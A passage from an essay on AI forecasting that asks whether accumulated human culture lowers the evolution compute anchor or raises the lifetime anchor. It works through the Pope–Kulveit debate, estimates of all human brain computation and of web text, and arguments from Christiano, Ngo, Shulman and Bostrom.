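Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, thinks this account of evolution is speculative at best. Many animals without anything like human culture pass on more than their genes. Some young animals copy their parents, and some parents teach. Mothers pass on microbes and chemical signals, and beavers leave dams that their offspring can use. Because such methods have evolved so often, Kulveit doubts that a vast amount of learning could easily have been passed on but wasn't. If passing on more of it were so valuable, he would expect other species to have done so long ago.

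Kulveit gives the example of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two parts of the monkey cortex. He takes this as evidence that monkeys could learn a great deal by imitation. A reader objected that few species have such cells, and that copying an action doesn't reveal why it works. It is also unclear how much knowledge monkeys actually pass on this way, and the number of mirror neurons doesn't show it.

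The comparison of toddlers with apes seems to favor Pope, because the children's biggest lead was in social learning. Kulveit's answer to evidence like this is that human genes have been adapting to life with culture for something like ten thousand generations, so children may be good at learning from others because their ancestors already had culture. He points out that chihuahuas differ greatly from wolves, but nobody would explain the breed by saying that wolves had an unused capacity for harmlessness. The test results show how modern humans differ from modern apes, but not which difference came first.

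Kulveit suggests that culture may differ in kind from a larger supply of data. A technique or belief can spread from brain to brain, and people copy some versions more than others, much as animals with some gene variants leave more offspring. Once each idea reached more than one new person on average, culture could spread and evolve by itself. This started a second evolutionary process, which ran in many brains at once and did not stop when any one of them died. Through it, people discovered fire, which reduced the energy they needed for digestion, and developed language and trade.

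Kulveit suggests that people may have been able to pass on plenty of knowledge long before they had much worth passing on. He imagines a spell that makes any of our ancestors 50 percent fitter if they repeat it exactly. The spell is only 128 bits long, and an ape that can imitate could easily learn it from another. But nothing changes until somebody stumbles on the right words, and then the change is sudden. Kulveit argues that nobody knows enough about how culture began to rule out such a sudden change, though he doesn't claim that one happened. He also argues that Pope's conclusion about AI depends on knowing how culture began.

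### Saturated channels

Pope replied that the other ways of passing on information already carry about as much as they can. A young animal that learns from its mother which plants are safe to eat has an advantage over one that has to find out for itself. But if each generation teaches its young only that same list, the species knows no more about plants after a thousand generations than after one.

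The difference is easy to write down. Let g be the information that selection adds to the genes in each generation, c a fixed amount that every generation learns from its elders, and k the lasting knowledge that each generation adds when culture accumulates. After t generations, the total is

saturated channel: g × t + c

unsaturated channel: g × t + k × t

The constant c raises the total, but the total still grows by g per generation. With accumulation, it grows by g + k per generation, and k can be much larger than g because brains learn much faster than selection works. Boyd and colleagues' models of imitation support the same conclusion.

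Pope was wrong to write that death wipes out everything an animal has learned. A reader of Kulveit's reply suggested saying instead that some of the learning survives but later generations don't improve on it. This change answers much of Kulveit's objection about other species, because beavers and monkeys are then counterexamples only if their knowledge builds up from one generation to the next.

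Kulveit did not accept that the channels are full. If monkeys have the neurons to learn much more by imitation, their parents could pass on more than they do. They probably don't because the extra knowledge isn't useful enough to justify the effort of passing it on. In that case, culture didn't need a bigger channel to develop, and something else could have made learning from others more worthwhile.

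The change might have been symbolic language. Kulveit compares it to a modem on an old telephone line. The wire can carry far more than a voice call uses, so adding a modem at each end greatly increases the flow of data without changing the wire. Language would likewise have let people tell each other much more with the brains and voices they already had. It also let a group work on the same problem together. An improvement like this can come much more suddenly than a gradual increase in how much each generation passes on.

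Pope's equations don't depend on who is right about this. If every generation passes on the same fixed amount, the total grows at g whether the channel is full or just not worth enlarging. But the reason the amount is fixed matters a great deal for explaining why only humans began to accumulate knowledge. Pope answered that he had never set out to explain that. For his purposes, it was enough that humans pass on far more than any other animal, which let them use the brain's much faster learning.

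### How much of the argument survives

Another critic's reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, describes Pope as claiming that cultural transmission fully explains the jump in human abilities, and Pope's original essay did say that he saw nothing else to explain. He retreated from this in the exchange with Kulveit, where he called the unused learning capacity necessary but not sufficient and allowed that many other conditions may have mattered. Kulveit complained that the theory was becoming harder to refute as it became more general, and asked whether the energy in firewood would also count if any untapped resource does.

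The weaker version is still useful. Individual brains learn far more than natural selection can encode in genes, and human knowledge accumulates across generations in a way that other animals' knowledge apparently does not. Neither Kulveit nor the other critics gave a good reason to doubt either claim. Much of what modern people know has therefore never been in anyone's genes, and their ancestors acquired it probably faster than natural selection could have encoded it.

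Worden's limit leaves room for very little new design in the human brain, but the genes may still have contributed a lot, because the amount of information in a genetic change is a poor guide to its effect. An instruction to grow more of the same circuits may take only a few bits but can give the brain several times as much computing power. The 128-bit spell is an imaginary example of how a little information can have a large effect. Selection could have added very few bits in the last 2 million years and still have made the changes that allowed culture to begin.

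A participant in the discussion proposed a simpler explanation, that brains are much better than evolution at finding solutions, step for step. Pope believes something similar about each update. But other mammals also have good brains and didn't build civilizations, so a better search process can't be the whole explanation unless human brains are also far better than theirs. Some form of accumulation still seems necessary.

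Pope's claim that the jump could happen only once is the hardest to defend, because it depends on what set off the growth of culture, and he has no account of that. Kulveit also thinks AI systems still waste learning in an obvious way. A new idea explained to GPT-4 doesn't carry over to a new conversation, whereas a person would remember it. Pope agrees that current training isn't perfectly efficient but doubts that the waste is anywhere near a billionfold. Neither of them calculated how much, if anything, could still be gained by retaining what models learn during use.

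## How much computation lies behind human culture

Human brains had to work out the knowledge that genes don't carry. But "the computation behind culture" can mean three different amounts, which may differ by many orders of magnitude.

The computation performed is everything human brains did while culture accumulated, a historical total like the evolution and lifetime anchors. The production compute is the computation needed to discover a body of knowledge, and it depends on how the discoverer searches. The learning compute is the computation needed to acquire knowledge that other people can teach or have written down. Production and learning compute can differ greatly. After the Polar Inuit lost the kayak, nobody in the group could reinvent it, but visitors could easily teach them how to make it.

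### Every human brain so far

The computation performed is the easiest of these to estimate, because it needs only three inputs. The multiplication below is an illustration, not a published estimate:

computation performed = (people ever born) × (seconds each one lived) × (FLOP/s per brain)

There have been about 117 billion births since modern humans appeared around 190,000 BCE, according to PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (PRB is the Population Reference Bureau, which compiles population statistics). If each person lived for a billion seconds, as in the lifetime anchor, and each brain ran at 1e15 FLOP/s, the total is

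1.2e11 × 1e9 × 1e15 ≈ 1e35 FLOP

The lifetime anchor's 32 years is longer than the average human life has been. PRB estimates that life expectancy at birth was only about 10 years for most of history, because so many children died. Dividing the births in each period by that period's birth rate gives a better estimate of the years people lived. The sum over all periods is about 2e12 years, or 17 years per birth, which lowers the total compute to 6e34 FLOP.

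PRB's figures are rough, since no population data exist for more than 99 percent of the human past. Its entry for 50,000 to 8000 BCE also looks about ten times too low for a population of two to five million. Correcting it would add only about 6 percent to the total, because so few people lived then.

PRB's count leaves out earlier human species, which also had culture. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. If 100,000 to a million of its members were alive at any time, their brains performed between 6e33 and 6e34 FLOP, or somewhat less because the earliest had smaller brains. These population sizes are guesses. Wolpert and Harper (2025) give a population of about 10,000 when *Homo sapiens* emerged, while *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom of fewer than ten million before farming. Even ten million people for two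 million years would give only 6e35 FLOP. With the more likely numbers, early humans at most double the total, which stays close to 1e35.

A tenfold error in any one of the number of people, the length of their lives or the brain's rate would change the total to 1e34 or 1e36. If all three were off tenfold in the same direction, the total would be 1e32 or 1e38. But an average lifespan of 320 years is implausible, and about two-thirds of all human life has been lived since 1 CE, a period for which population estimates are much better. Estimates for the Roman Empire, for example, differ by a factor of two.

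Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the brain's rate, since a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives between 1e33 and 1e37 FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 is needed at under 10 percent. At 1e15 FLOP/s the total is 1e35 FLOP, which would probably let computers do the work of all those brains, given the right software. This doesn't imply that the brain does anything like floating-point arithmetic. The total is roughly a hundred billion times the lifetime anchor, and this ratio is more certain than the total itself because both figures use the same rate.

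Bostrom (2003) made a similar count long before Cotra's report. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, he estimated how much computation a future civilization would need to simulate the entire mental history of humankind. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 1e14 to 1e17 operations per second. He gave the total as 1e33 to 1e36 operations, but his inputs multiply to 1.5e34 to 1.5e37, more than ten times as much. This doesn't affect his argument, which allows for errors of several orders of magnitude. At 1e15 operations per second, his other inputs give 1.5e35 operations.

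### Brain time and discovery

Most of this computation had nothing to do with discovery. Brains keep working during sleep, and while awake they use much of their computation for seeing, moving and recognizing faces.

The same amount of brain time has also produced very different amounts of knowledge. By PRB's population figures, people lived a total of about 4.4e11 years between 1 CE and 1200, and about 4.6e11 years between 1900 and 2022. Each period comes to about 1.4e34 FLOP, but people in the later one developed antibiotics, nuclear physics and computers. Wolpert and Harper think human cognitive potential has hardly changed since the species emerged, so better brains are an unlikely explanation. People after 1900 had more schooling, better instruments and a much larger stock of earlier discoveries to build on, and the computation needed for a discovery depends heavily on what the discoverer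 already knows.

People also discovered many things more than once. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, and a group that lost a tool might have to invent it again. Someone who wanted to rediscover human knowledge with as little computation as possible would need to make each discovery only once.

Some of the unsuccessful thinking was useful, though, because a search consists mostly of failed attempts and nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed. Pope's illustrative surviving fraction of one ten-thousandth would leave 1e31 FLOP, but this would greatly underestimate the compute needed to produce human culture if the successes depended on many failures that left no trace.

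The way people search for new ideas matters too. In *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation*, Gabora (2013) contrasts human invention with computer programs modeled on natural selection, which generate many solutions at random, a few of which may work. People generate few solutions but choose them by reasoning and association. In her computer model of culture, simple agents invent actions and copy their neighbors. Agents limited to single-step actions settled on a fixed set of good ones, while agents that could chain thoughts kept finding better ones. The model is far simpler than any human society, but it illustrates how the same number of minds can discover much more by thinking differently.

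A machine might need less computation than people did. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, started from random moves and used no human games. It became stronger than any human player after training on 4.9 million games against itself, according to Carlsmith. At an hour per game, two people would need about 560 years of nonstop play to play that many. The millions of people who developed human knowledge of Go over many centuries played far more.

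Go is an unusually easy case because a program can play a whole game by itself and determine who won. To find out which plants are poisonous or whether a drug works, somebody has to try them. Extra computation may help people choose better experiments, but it can't replace all of them. For much of human knowledge, an estimate in FLOP would therefore leave out a large part of the work needed to produce it. The 1e35 figure is also not a maximum, since a method less efficient than human thought could need far more.

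### The time spent writing

Another approach is to count only the knowledge that people wrote down, since language models learn mostly from text. The best-known estimate of the amount of text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they later updated with figures for 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, and allowing for uncertainty in each number, the indexed web contains about 5.1e14 tokens, though it could contain as few as 1.3e14 or as many as 2.1e15.

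They then adjusted this estimate to include only text useful for training, and to account for its reuse. Between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text seems good enough to train on without much loss of performance. But a model can train on the same text several times, and they assumed this could be worth up to five times as much text. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an "effective stock" of about 4e14 tokens. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) gives the same figure.

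A token is about 0.8 words of English, so 4e14 tokens are about 3e14 words. Cotra notes that a good typist writes slightly more than one word per second. At one word per second, the brain time needed to type the stock is

3e14 words × 1 second per word × 1e15 FLOP/s = 3e29 FLOP

Villalobos and colleagues calculate, as an illustration, that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 7e13 words in a year. These typists would need between four and five years to reproduce the stock of text. Divided equally among everyone ever born, the work comes to about 45 minutes of typing per person.

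The result depends on which text one counts. The unadjusted indexed web gives 4e29 FLOP, and its higher-quality text, counted only once, gives between 4e28 and 2e29 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that the whole web, including social media and private messages, contains about 3.1e15 tokens. Typing all of it would take 2.5e30 FLOP.

None of these figures measures the computation needed to produce what the text contains, because most of the work behind a text happens before anyone types it. A scientist might spend 2,000 hours on the research for a 5,000-word paper that takes less than an hour and a half to type. If every text on the web had needed that much work per word, the total would be about 4e32 FLOP, over a thousand times the computation for the typing but still much less than 1e35. Most web pages took far less work, and many only repeat what other people have written.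 The text also omits skills that people usually teach by showing, such as how to shape the frame of a kayak.

### The cost of reading it all

Villalobos and colleagues also give a figure that comes close to a learning cost. They expected language models to use up the effective stock around 2028 if training runs kept growing as they had been, and they estimated that a single run on all of it would take about 5e28 FLOP. They assumed that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, and that the best use of a given amount of computation is to have about 20 tokens for every parameter. A model trained on 4e14 tokens would then have 2e13 parameters, so training it would take

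6 × 2e13 × 4e14 ≈ 5e28 FLOP

A model a fifth of that size could process the same text with about 1e28 FLOP, though it would presumably learn less from it. A person reading four words per second would need about 2.5 million years to read the text, and their brain would perform 8e28 FLOP in that time. The two results are close only by coincidence, because the model's total depends on the size engineers choose for it.

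Going through a text once doesn't guarantee that the reader understands it, so 5e28 FLOP is the compute for one particular attempt to learn from the record. That figure may be too low if understanding requires practice or experiments. But nobody needs to know everything people have written. An educated adult has learned enough to hold a job and perhaps to make new discoveries, all within the lifetime anchor's 1e24 FLOP.

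### Between the two anchors

| Amount | What kind of figure it is | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One brain from birth to about age 32 | Lifetime anchor | 1e24 |
| Training one model on the effective stock of text (Villalobos and colleagues) | Learning cost, by one method | 5e28 |
| Typing out the same stock | Computation performed, typing only | 3e29 |
| Everything human brains have ever done | Computation performed | 1e35 |
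| All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | Evolution anchor | 1e41 |

The table has no row for the computation needed to produce human culture because there is no agreed way to estimate it. A machine could need much less than 1e35 if it can avoid most of the waste in human history. The amount of typing is not a useful lower limit, because typing was such a small part of the work.

The total for all human brains, about 1e35 FLOP, is only about a millionth of the evolution anchor, so counting culture separately would not noticeably change that anchor. Adding culture's computation to the lifetime anchor, however, would raise that figure by eleven orders of magnitude. Humans before farming also had a tiny share of the world's neurons. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Shulman and Bostrom estimate about 1e25 neurons in all the world's animals and under 1e18 in all the people alive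 at one time in that period.

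## Whether culture makes the evolution figure too high

If AI developers can get human knowledge from books and websites, they may not need anything close to evolution's 1e41 FLOP. The argument for this has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Most of the human advantage over other apes is accumulated culture.
2. Nearly all of that culture accumulated after human ancestors already had brains that could learn it.
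3. AI developers receive culture as data.
4. So they need to reproduce only the learner, a system that can absorb culture as a person does.
5. So the evolution anchor of 1e41 FLOP is too high.

The first premise is well supported if "advantage" means modern people's knowledge and tools, but less certain if it means their ability to learn and reason. Toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on physical tasks, but the tests were coarse, and many researchers think individual intelligence improved too.

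The timing in the second premise is roughly right. People left Africa about 60,000 years ago and spread quickly around the world, and culture adapts tools much faster than genetic evolution adapts bodies, according to *The cultural evolution of technology*. Sixty thousand years is about 3,000 generations, a tiny part of the roughly 100 million that animals with brains have lived through. But the human brain grew for most of the last 2 million years, and early humans had some culture during that time. The learner that developers need may therefore include brain changes that culture caused.

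The third premise is true of knowledge that people have written down, though not of skills they teach only by showing.

### What the 1e41 FLOP covers

Even if all three premises are true and developers need only the learner, it doesn't follow that 1e41 is too high. Almost all the computation in the evolution anchor went into producing the learner. All human brains together account for only about a millionth of the total, so leaving them out barely changes the estimate.

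A more generous subtraction hardly helps. Suppose culture explains the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees, so that developers could stop at a brain like that of their last common ancestor, which lived about 6 million years ago. They could then leave out everything all animals have computed since. At Cotra's rate of 1e25 FLOP/s for the world's nematodes, 6 million years, or 1.9e14 seconds, comes to

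1e25 FLOP/s × 1.9e14 seconds ≈ 2e39 FLOP

This is 2 percent of the anchor, and the other 98 percent came before that ancestor lived. The argument is a comparison of humans with other apes, so it can't show that producing an ape's brain took little compute.

The argument's conclusion follows only if at least one of two further premises is true. The first, which is the only one about culture, is that learning from a record replaces abilities that evolution had to build into the brain. The second is that engineers can find the learner with much less computation than evolution used.

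### Replacing inborn abilities

A system that reads billions of pages might learn from descriptions some of what babies may be born knowing about faces, language and objects. Developers wouldn't have to find a design that already contains that knowledge. Culture may be unusually good training material, because people have adapted it over generations to be easy to learn, pass on and recombine. The forum post *is there a culture overhang* suggests that AI should also benefit from these adaptations, to the extent that it works on principles similar to those of human intelligence.

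That condition might not hold, because writers leave out most of what their readers already know, such as what happens to a dropped cup. People may learn easily from a text only because they already have the abilities that developers hope to skip.

Worden's illustrative limit of about 10 million bits on the information in the design of an animal's brain allows a rough estimate of how much this premise could lower the anchor. If the computation needed is proportional to the information that selection has to supply, a record that replaced 90 percent of that information would lower the anchor to 1e40 FLOP, and one that replaced 99 percent would lower it to 1e39. Even replacing all but one bit would lower it by only seven orders of magnitude.

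The proportionality assumption is crude because selection works on many traits at once and some bits are much harder to find than others. If the record supplied facts about cups and faces but not the ability to learn efficiently, and that ability was the hard part to find, the saving would be close to zero.

The same forum post predicts that AI trained on culture will quickly catch up with the most advanced human knowledge and then have more trouble going beyond it. If AGI has to make new discoveries as well as learn old ones, culture replaces less of what evolution built.

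### How wasteful evolution's search was

Pope stresses that most of what an animal learned disappeared when it died, so most of the computation in the anchor might seem to have been wasted.

An animal's learning also tested its brain design, even though the knowledge died with the animal. To find out which of two brain designs learns better, a search has to run both and compare the results. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that testing the candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the better ones, that takes the most computation. They think a test for intelligence might have to include development, learning and thought. The lost learning was therefore wasted only if a shorter test would have identified the better design.

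Shulman and Bostrom think shorter tests probably would work. They also list ways natural selection was inefficient at producing intelligence. Much of the selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites. A better brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. The same lethal mutations keep appearing, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. Engineers could avoid much of this by giving their candidates a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests.

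They made their own estimate of evolution's computation, based on 1e25 neurons alive at a time for a billion years. They calculated that repeating all of it in one year would require a computer running at 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, or 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP in total. The low end of that range looks about a thousand times too low, since even the simplest neuron models they describe need about 1 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the total is 3e41 FLOP, close to Cotra's estimate.

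They expect that a better search would save many orders of magnitude, but they couldn't find a basis for estimating whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. Cutting Cotra's figure by 25 orders of magnitude would leave 1e16 FLOP, which a human brain performs in ten seconds, so a saving that large makes sense only for estimates that use the most detailed neuron models.

AI developers search very differently from evolution. They put most of their computation into one big model, and they can use small models to tune the training process first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. When developers automate part of the search, the automated search usually adjusts a few settings, such as the number of layers, inside an algorithm that people designed. Steven Byrnes makes this point in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*.

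The people who design these algorithms have inherited centuries of mathematics and science, so culture helps with finding the learner as well as with teaching it. Their own thinking would add very little to the total, since ten thousand researchers working for 32 years would contribute about 1e28 FLOP of brain time. This is a better reason to expect a large saving than the availability of culture as data, but it works only if people can design a general learner. Forecasters turned to biology because they didn't know how hard that would be.

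### Christiano's argument about late selection

Paul Christiano argues more specifically that, for most of evolutionary history, selection did not favor the abilities that later made humans so powerful. He was answering people who expect a sudden jump in AI because human abilities grew so suddenly, and was not writing about the evolution anchor.

A chimpanzee's success depends very little on technology, science or accumulated culture. There could therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things but that selection has never favored. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, and Christiano thinks individuals barely benefit from passing knowledge on to the next generation, even though the group benefits enormously. Selection also can't favor a trait for its future value to distant descendants. But when circumstances change, a trait that hardly mattered can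 become very important and then improve quickly.

AI developers try to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more steadily. Richard Ngo quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it "changing selection pressures".

If Christiano is right, only the last part of evolution's search was directed at the abilities developers care about most. If between 100,000 and a million human ancestors were alive at any time in the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, and their brains ran at no more than 1e15 FLOP/s, they performed at most 2e34 to 2e35 FLOP. Even the higher figure is only two millionths of the anchor. But their evolution started from an ape, which developers don't have, and these figures leave out the computation that produced it.

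In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a reader defended Christiano with the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it very fast. Someone who tracked only his algebra would see a sudden jump, but he had neglected algebra because he was trying to learn physics, not by mistake. The example explains the jump well. But the physicist learned algebra quickly because of all the physics he already knew, so a quick last step is poor evidence that little learning was needed in total.

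### Why other animals have so little culture

If simple changes would give chimpanzees culture, it is puzzling that no other species has evolved anything like human culture. Ngo divides the relevant abilities into general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees are pretty good at the general and social skills but seriously lack the cultural ones. He considers three explanations for the puzzle and gives each a very rough probability of being the most important. He doesn't discuss the evolution anchor, so the last column of the table is an inference from his explanations.

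| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Probability | Implication for the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| The skills aren't very useful until general and social skills are good enough | 40% | Evolution had to develop the other skills first |
| Selection doesn't directly favor them | 45% | A search aimed at culture could find them sooner |
| They are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% | Evolution had to develop the other skills first, and cultural skills may be costly too |

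Experiments by Lewis and Laland support the idea that culture is not useful until an animal copies accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1 / (1 − p) learners before somebody gets it wrong:

- p = 0.90 gives 10 learners
- p = 0.95 gives 20 learners
- p = 0.99 gives 100 learners

A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. One reader objected that the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually, because some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish, for example, is easier to copy than building a house. *The cultural evolution of technology* acknowledges that nobody knows how accurate cultural learning is outside the laboratory. This makes it hard to tell whether human ancestors crossed a threshold.

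The explanation that selection doesn't favor cultural skills is closest to Christiano's. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener. Speakers can lie, and a listener who learns something valuable may never give anything in return. Ngo doubts that these obstacles were decisive, because chimpanzees and other animals evolved altruistic behavior despite similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. He still gives this explanation the highest probability because he thinks a few thousand years of strong selective breeding could plausibly give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

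Ngo's main example of complexity is infants' ability to learn a language. This ability looks very sophisticated, and it may have depended on general abilities that evolved earlier.

Ngo thus assigns a 55 percent probability to explanations in which other skills had to come first. Even in the remaining 45 percent of cases, only the cultural skills would take little compute to evolve, since chimpanzees already have good general and social skills.

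He also gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. By simple changes he means ones that moderately strong selection for culture could produce relatively quickly, such as in 100,000 years. Over that time, the brains of 100,000 chimpanzees, each computing at a third of the human rate, would use about 1e32 FLOP. So the last step could have taken even less compute than the ancestors' 2e34 to 2e35 FLOP. Ngo leans slightly toward thinking that monkeys deliberately bred for progress toward a technological civilization would still progress about as abruptly as humans did.

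Ngo also doubts that developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful, and gives this only a 30 percent chance. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* criticized them, and he suspects that nobody would have predicted the value of cultural learning without having seen it. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want, and instead train AI on whatever is easiest to measure. Ngo accepts that developers have an advantage over evolution when it comes to culture, because they can copy the human example, but he adds that people still understand little about how their own intelligence works.

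### Culture as an overhang

Culture may also have had to wait for the right conditions. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues describe a simulation in which animals are born, learn alone or from others, move between groups, and survive or die. A larger brain holds more useful knowledge but is more expensive to grow. Culture accumulated only when four conditions held together:

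- Animals copied one another very accurately.
- The environment rewarded knowledge.
- Animals were moderately good at learning alone.
- The most knowledgeable animals did not have far more offspring than the rest.

When successful animals had too many offspring, big-brained animals that learned alone took over. The population lost its variety in social learning, could no longer pick up knowledge easily, and eventually died out. But under the right conditions, bigger brains and social learning reinforced each other. Animals with bigger brains learned more, their groups grew, and larger groups gave each learner more knowledge to copy.

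Some people see this as evidence of an overhang, unused potential that a small change can release. AI might have one too. Once systems learn well enough on their own, they could start building on one another's results and improve very quickly.

The simulation offers some support for a lower evolution anchor. If much of the delay came from waiting for a rich environment or the right mating system, developers can skip that wait. In the simulation, the burden a brain places on an animal also grows faster than the brain's size, and animals die. Computers don't face either limit in the same way.

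But brains in the simulation grew along with culture and partly because of it. Selection favored better social learners whenever conditions were right, so their ability to learn was still evolving after culture began. This counts against the second premise and against Christiano's view that selection was mostly directed at other things. The simulated animals could learn from the start, so the results don't show how much computation it takes to evolve an animal that learns.

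The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers a more promising argument for a lower figure. She suggests that people may develop their ability for social learning through culture, using their temperament, working memory and attention, rather than inherit it as a special ability. If she is right, culture provides part of people's ability to learn as well as what they learn, so developers have something simpler to reproduce, though they would still need the working memory and attention.

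### The learner as the hard part

A brain that can sustain culture may instead have been very hard to evolve. Culture took off quickly compared with everything before it, as we would also expect if the hard step, evolving the brain, was already complete. Many animals learn well, but only one surviving lineage accumulates knowledge on a large scale. General reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have appeared in that lineage at about the same time, which would be a strange coincidence if neither depended on the other.

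On this view, culture does not make the evolution anchor too high. Developers can use existing culture without recreating it, but they still have to find the brain design that made it possible, and nearly all of the 1e41 FLOP went into that search.

Worden's conclusion that humans mainly have more of the circuits other primates have is some evidence that the last step, from an ape's brain to a human's, was not long and difficult. That step could then be largely a matter of scaling up, which engineers are good at. Somebody would still have to find the circuits, so the difficulty would move to an earlier stage rather than disappear.

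### Whether evolution was lucky

Even people who think culture doesn't make the figure too high are inferring from evolution's success that 1e41 FLOP is enough. Shulman and Bostrom explain why observer selection effects make this inference risky. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, any observer who considers the question will live on a planet where it evolved. If evolution on Earth was extraordinarily lucky, the same amount of computation would probably not produce human-level intelligence again, and the evolution anchor would be too low.

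How much evolution's success proves depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some kind. The self-indication assumption is that they should also favor theories in which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. One person finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 percent would be after tails. If she adds self-indication, she starts by thinking tails 100 times as likely, because it produces 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

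Self-indication strongly favors the theory that intelligence evolves easily, because many more planets would then have observers. In the example above, it would favor this theory by a factor of around 10^1000, enough to outweigh nearly any evidence. Some people object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under self-sampling, human evolution by itself doesn't show whether intelligence evolves easily, so researchers have to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee.

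The intelligence of other animals suggests that evolution can get from a very simple nervous system to a fairly complex brain without extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lines split from the human line about 300 million and 100 million years ago. These animals are evidence about luck because observers could exist without any of them.

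The evidence doesn't cover the step that matters most to the cultural argument, from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow to human-level intelligence. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that fit the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, it may be a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow, or the common ancestor may by luck have had an unusually extensible kind of brain. The lack of a second species with human abilities doesn't settle the question, because humans drove their closest relatives to extinction and may have prevented other such species from evolving.

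Timing provides another clue. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence needs n such steps in a row, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to t^n. Intelligence that evolves at all would therefore usually evolve late. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing as early as humans did is

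(4.5 / 5.6)^7 ≈ 0.22

which agrees with the 21 percent that the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With many more steps, it would be surprising to have so much time left over.

The hard steps would also tend to be spread out. If the last of seven was completed when modern humans appeared, the other six could have come at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million years is under 1 percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step occurred after the split from chimpanzees. This rules out a long series of lucky changes between apes and humans, but a single hard step would be enough to make a brain capable of culture a fluke.

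Ege Erdil's correction of up to six orders of magnitude comes from the same kind of model. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he combined it with Hanson's estimate that a civilization likely to spread through space arises on only about one planet in 1e20. Rerunning evolution on that many planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to the anchor, but a longer run on one planet would take far less compute. With six hard steps, a run about 2,000 times as long raises the chance of success by a factor of 1e20, provided the simulated planet stays habitable. Erdil also argues that the correction could be zero, because he thinks the abilities relevant to general intelligence all appeared within the last 10 million years, far less than the roughly 300 million years between hard steps in Hanson's model.

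### How far the figure can move

| What developers could leave out | Premise it depends on | What remains (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything human brains have computed | Culture comes as data | 1e41 |
| Everything animals have computed since the split from chimpanzees | Culture explains the whole human advantage | 1e41, less 2% |
| 90 to 99 percent of the information in the brain's design | Records replace inborn abilities, and cost is proportional to information | 1e39 to 1e40 |
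| Search that wasn't useful for finding intelligence, at Shulman and Bostrom's lowest saving | Engineers search much better than evolution | 1e36 |
| Everything before the split from chimpanzees | An ape-level learner costs almost nothing | 2e35 or less |

Culture could justify lowering the evolution estimate by at most about one or two orders of magnitude, and only if a cultural record can replace abilities that evolution had to build in. Even this is a guess, because nobody has measured how much of the brain's design such a record could replace.

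The larger reduction to 1e36 FLOP depends on engineers being better at searching than natural selection, which could be true even if humans had no culture. Cotra already cited this kind of inefficiency as a reason to treat 1e41 as nearly an upper bound, so a forecaster who follows her and then lowers the bound for the same reason counts it twice. Erdil's correction could also cancel the whole reduction.

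The lowest figure in the table is right only if an ape-level learner takes little compute to produce. Christiano's argument and Ngo's favorite explanation are about what happened after apes existed, so neither supports that premise. Evidence for it would have to come from machine learning.

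## Whether culture makes the lifetime figure too low

The lifetime anchor of 1e24 FLOP is the computation one brain performs in its first 32 years. Nobody spends those years working everything out alone. A child learns a language that took many generations to develop, and then school subjects that other people discovered, checked and put in an order that beginners can follow. This suggests that the anchor is too low:

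1. An adult's abilities depend on material that earlier generations discovered, selected and arranged for teaching.
2. The 1e24 FLOP includes none of the computation that went into this material.
3. So the figure understates what human-level ability cost.

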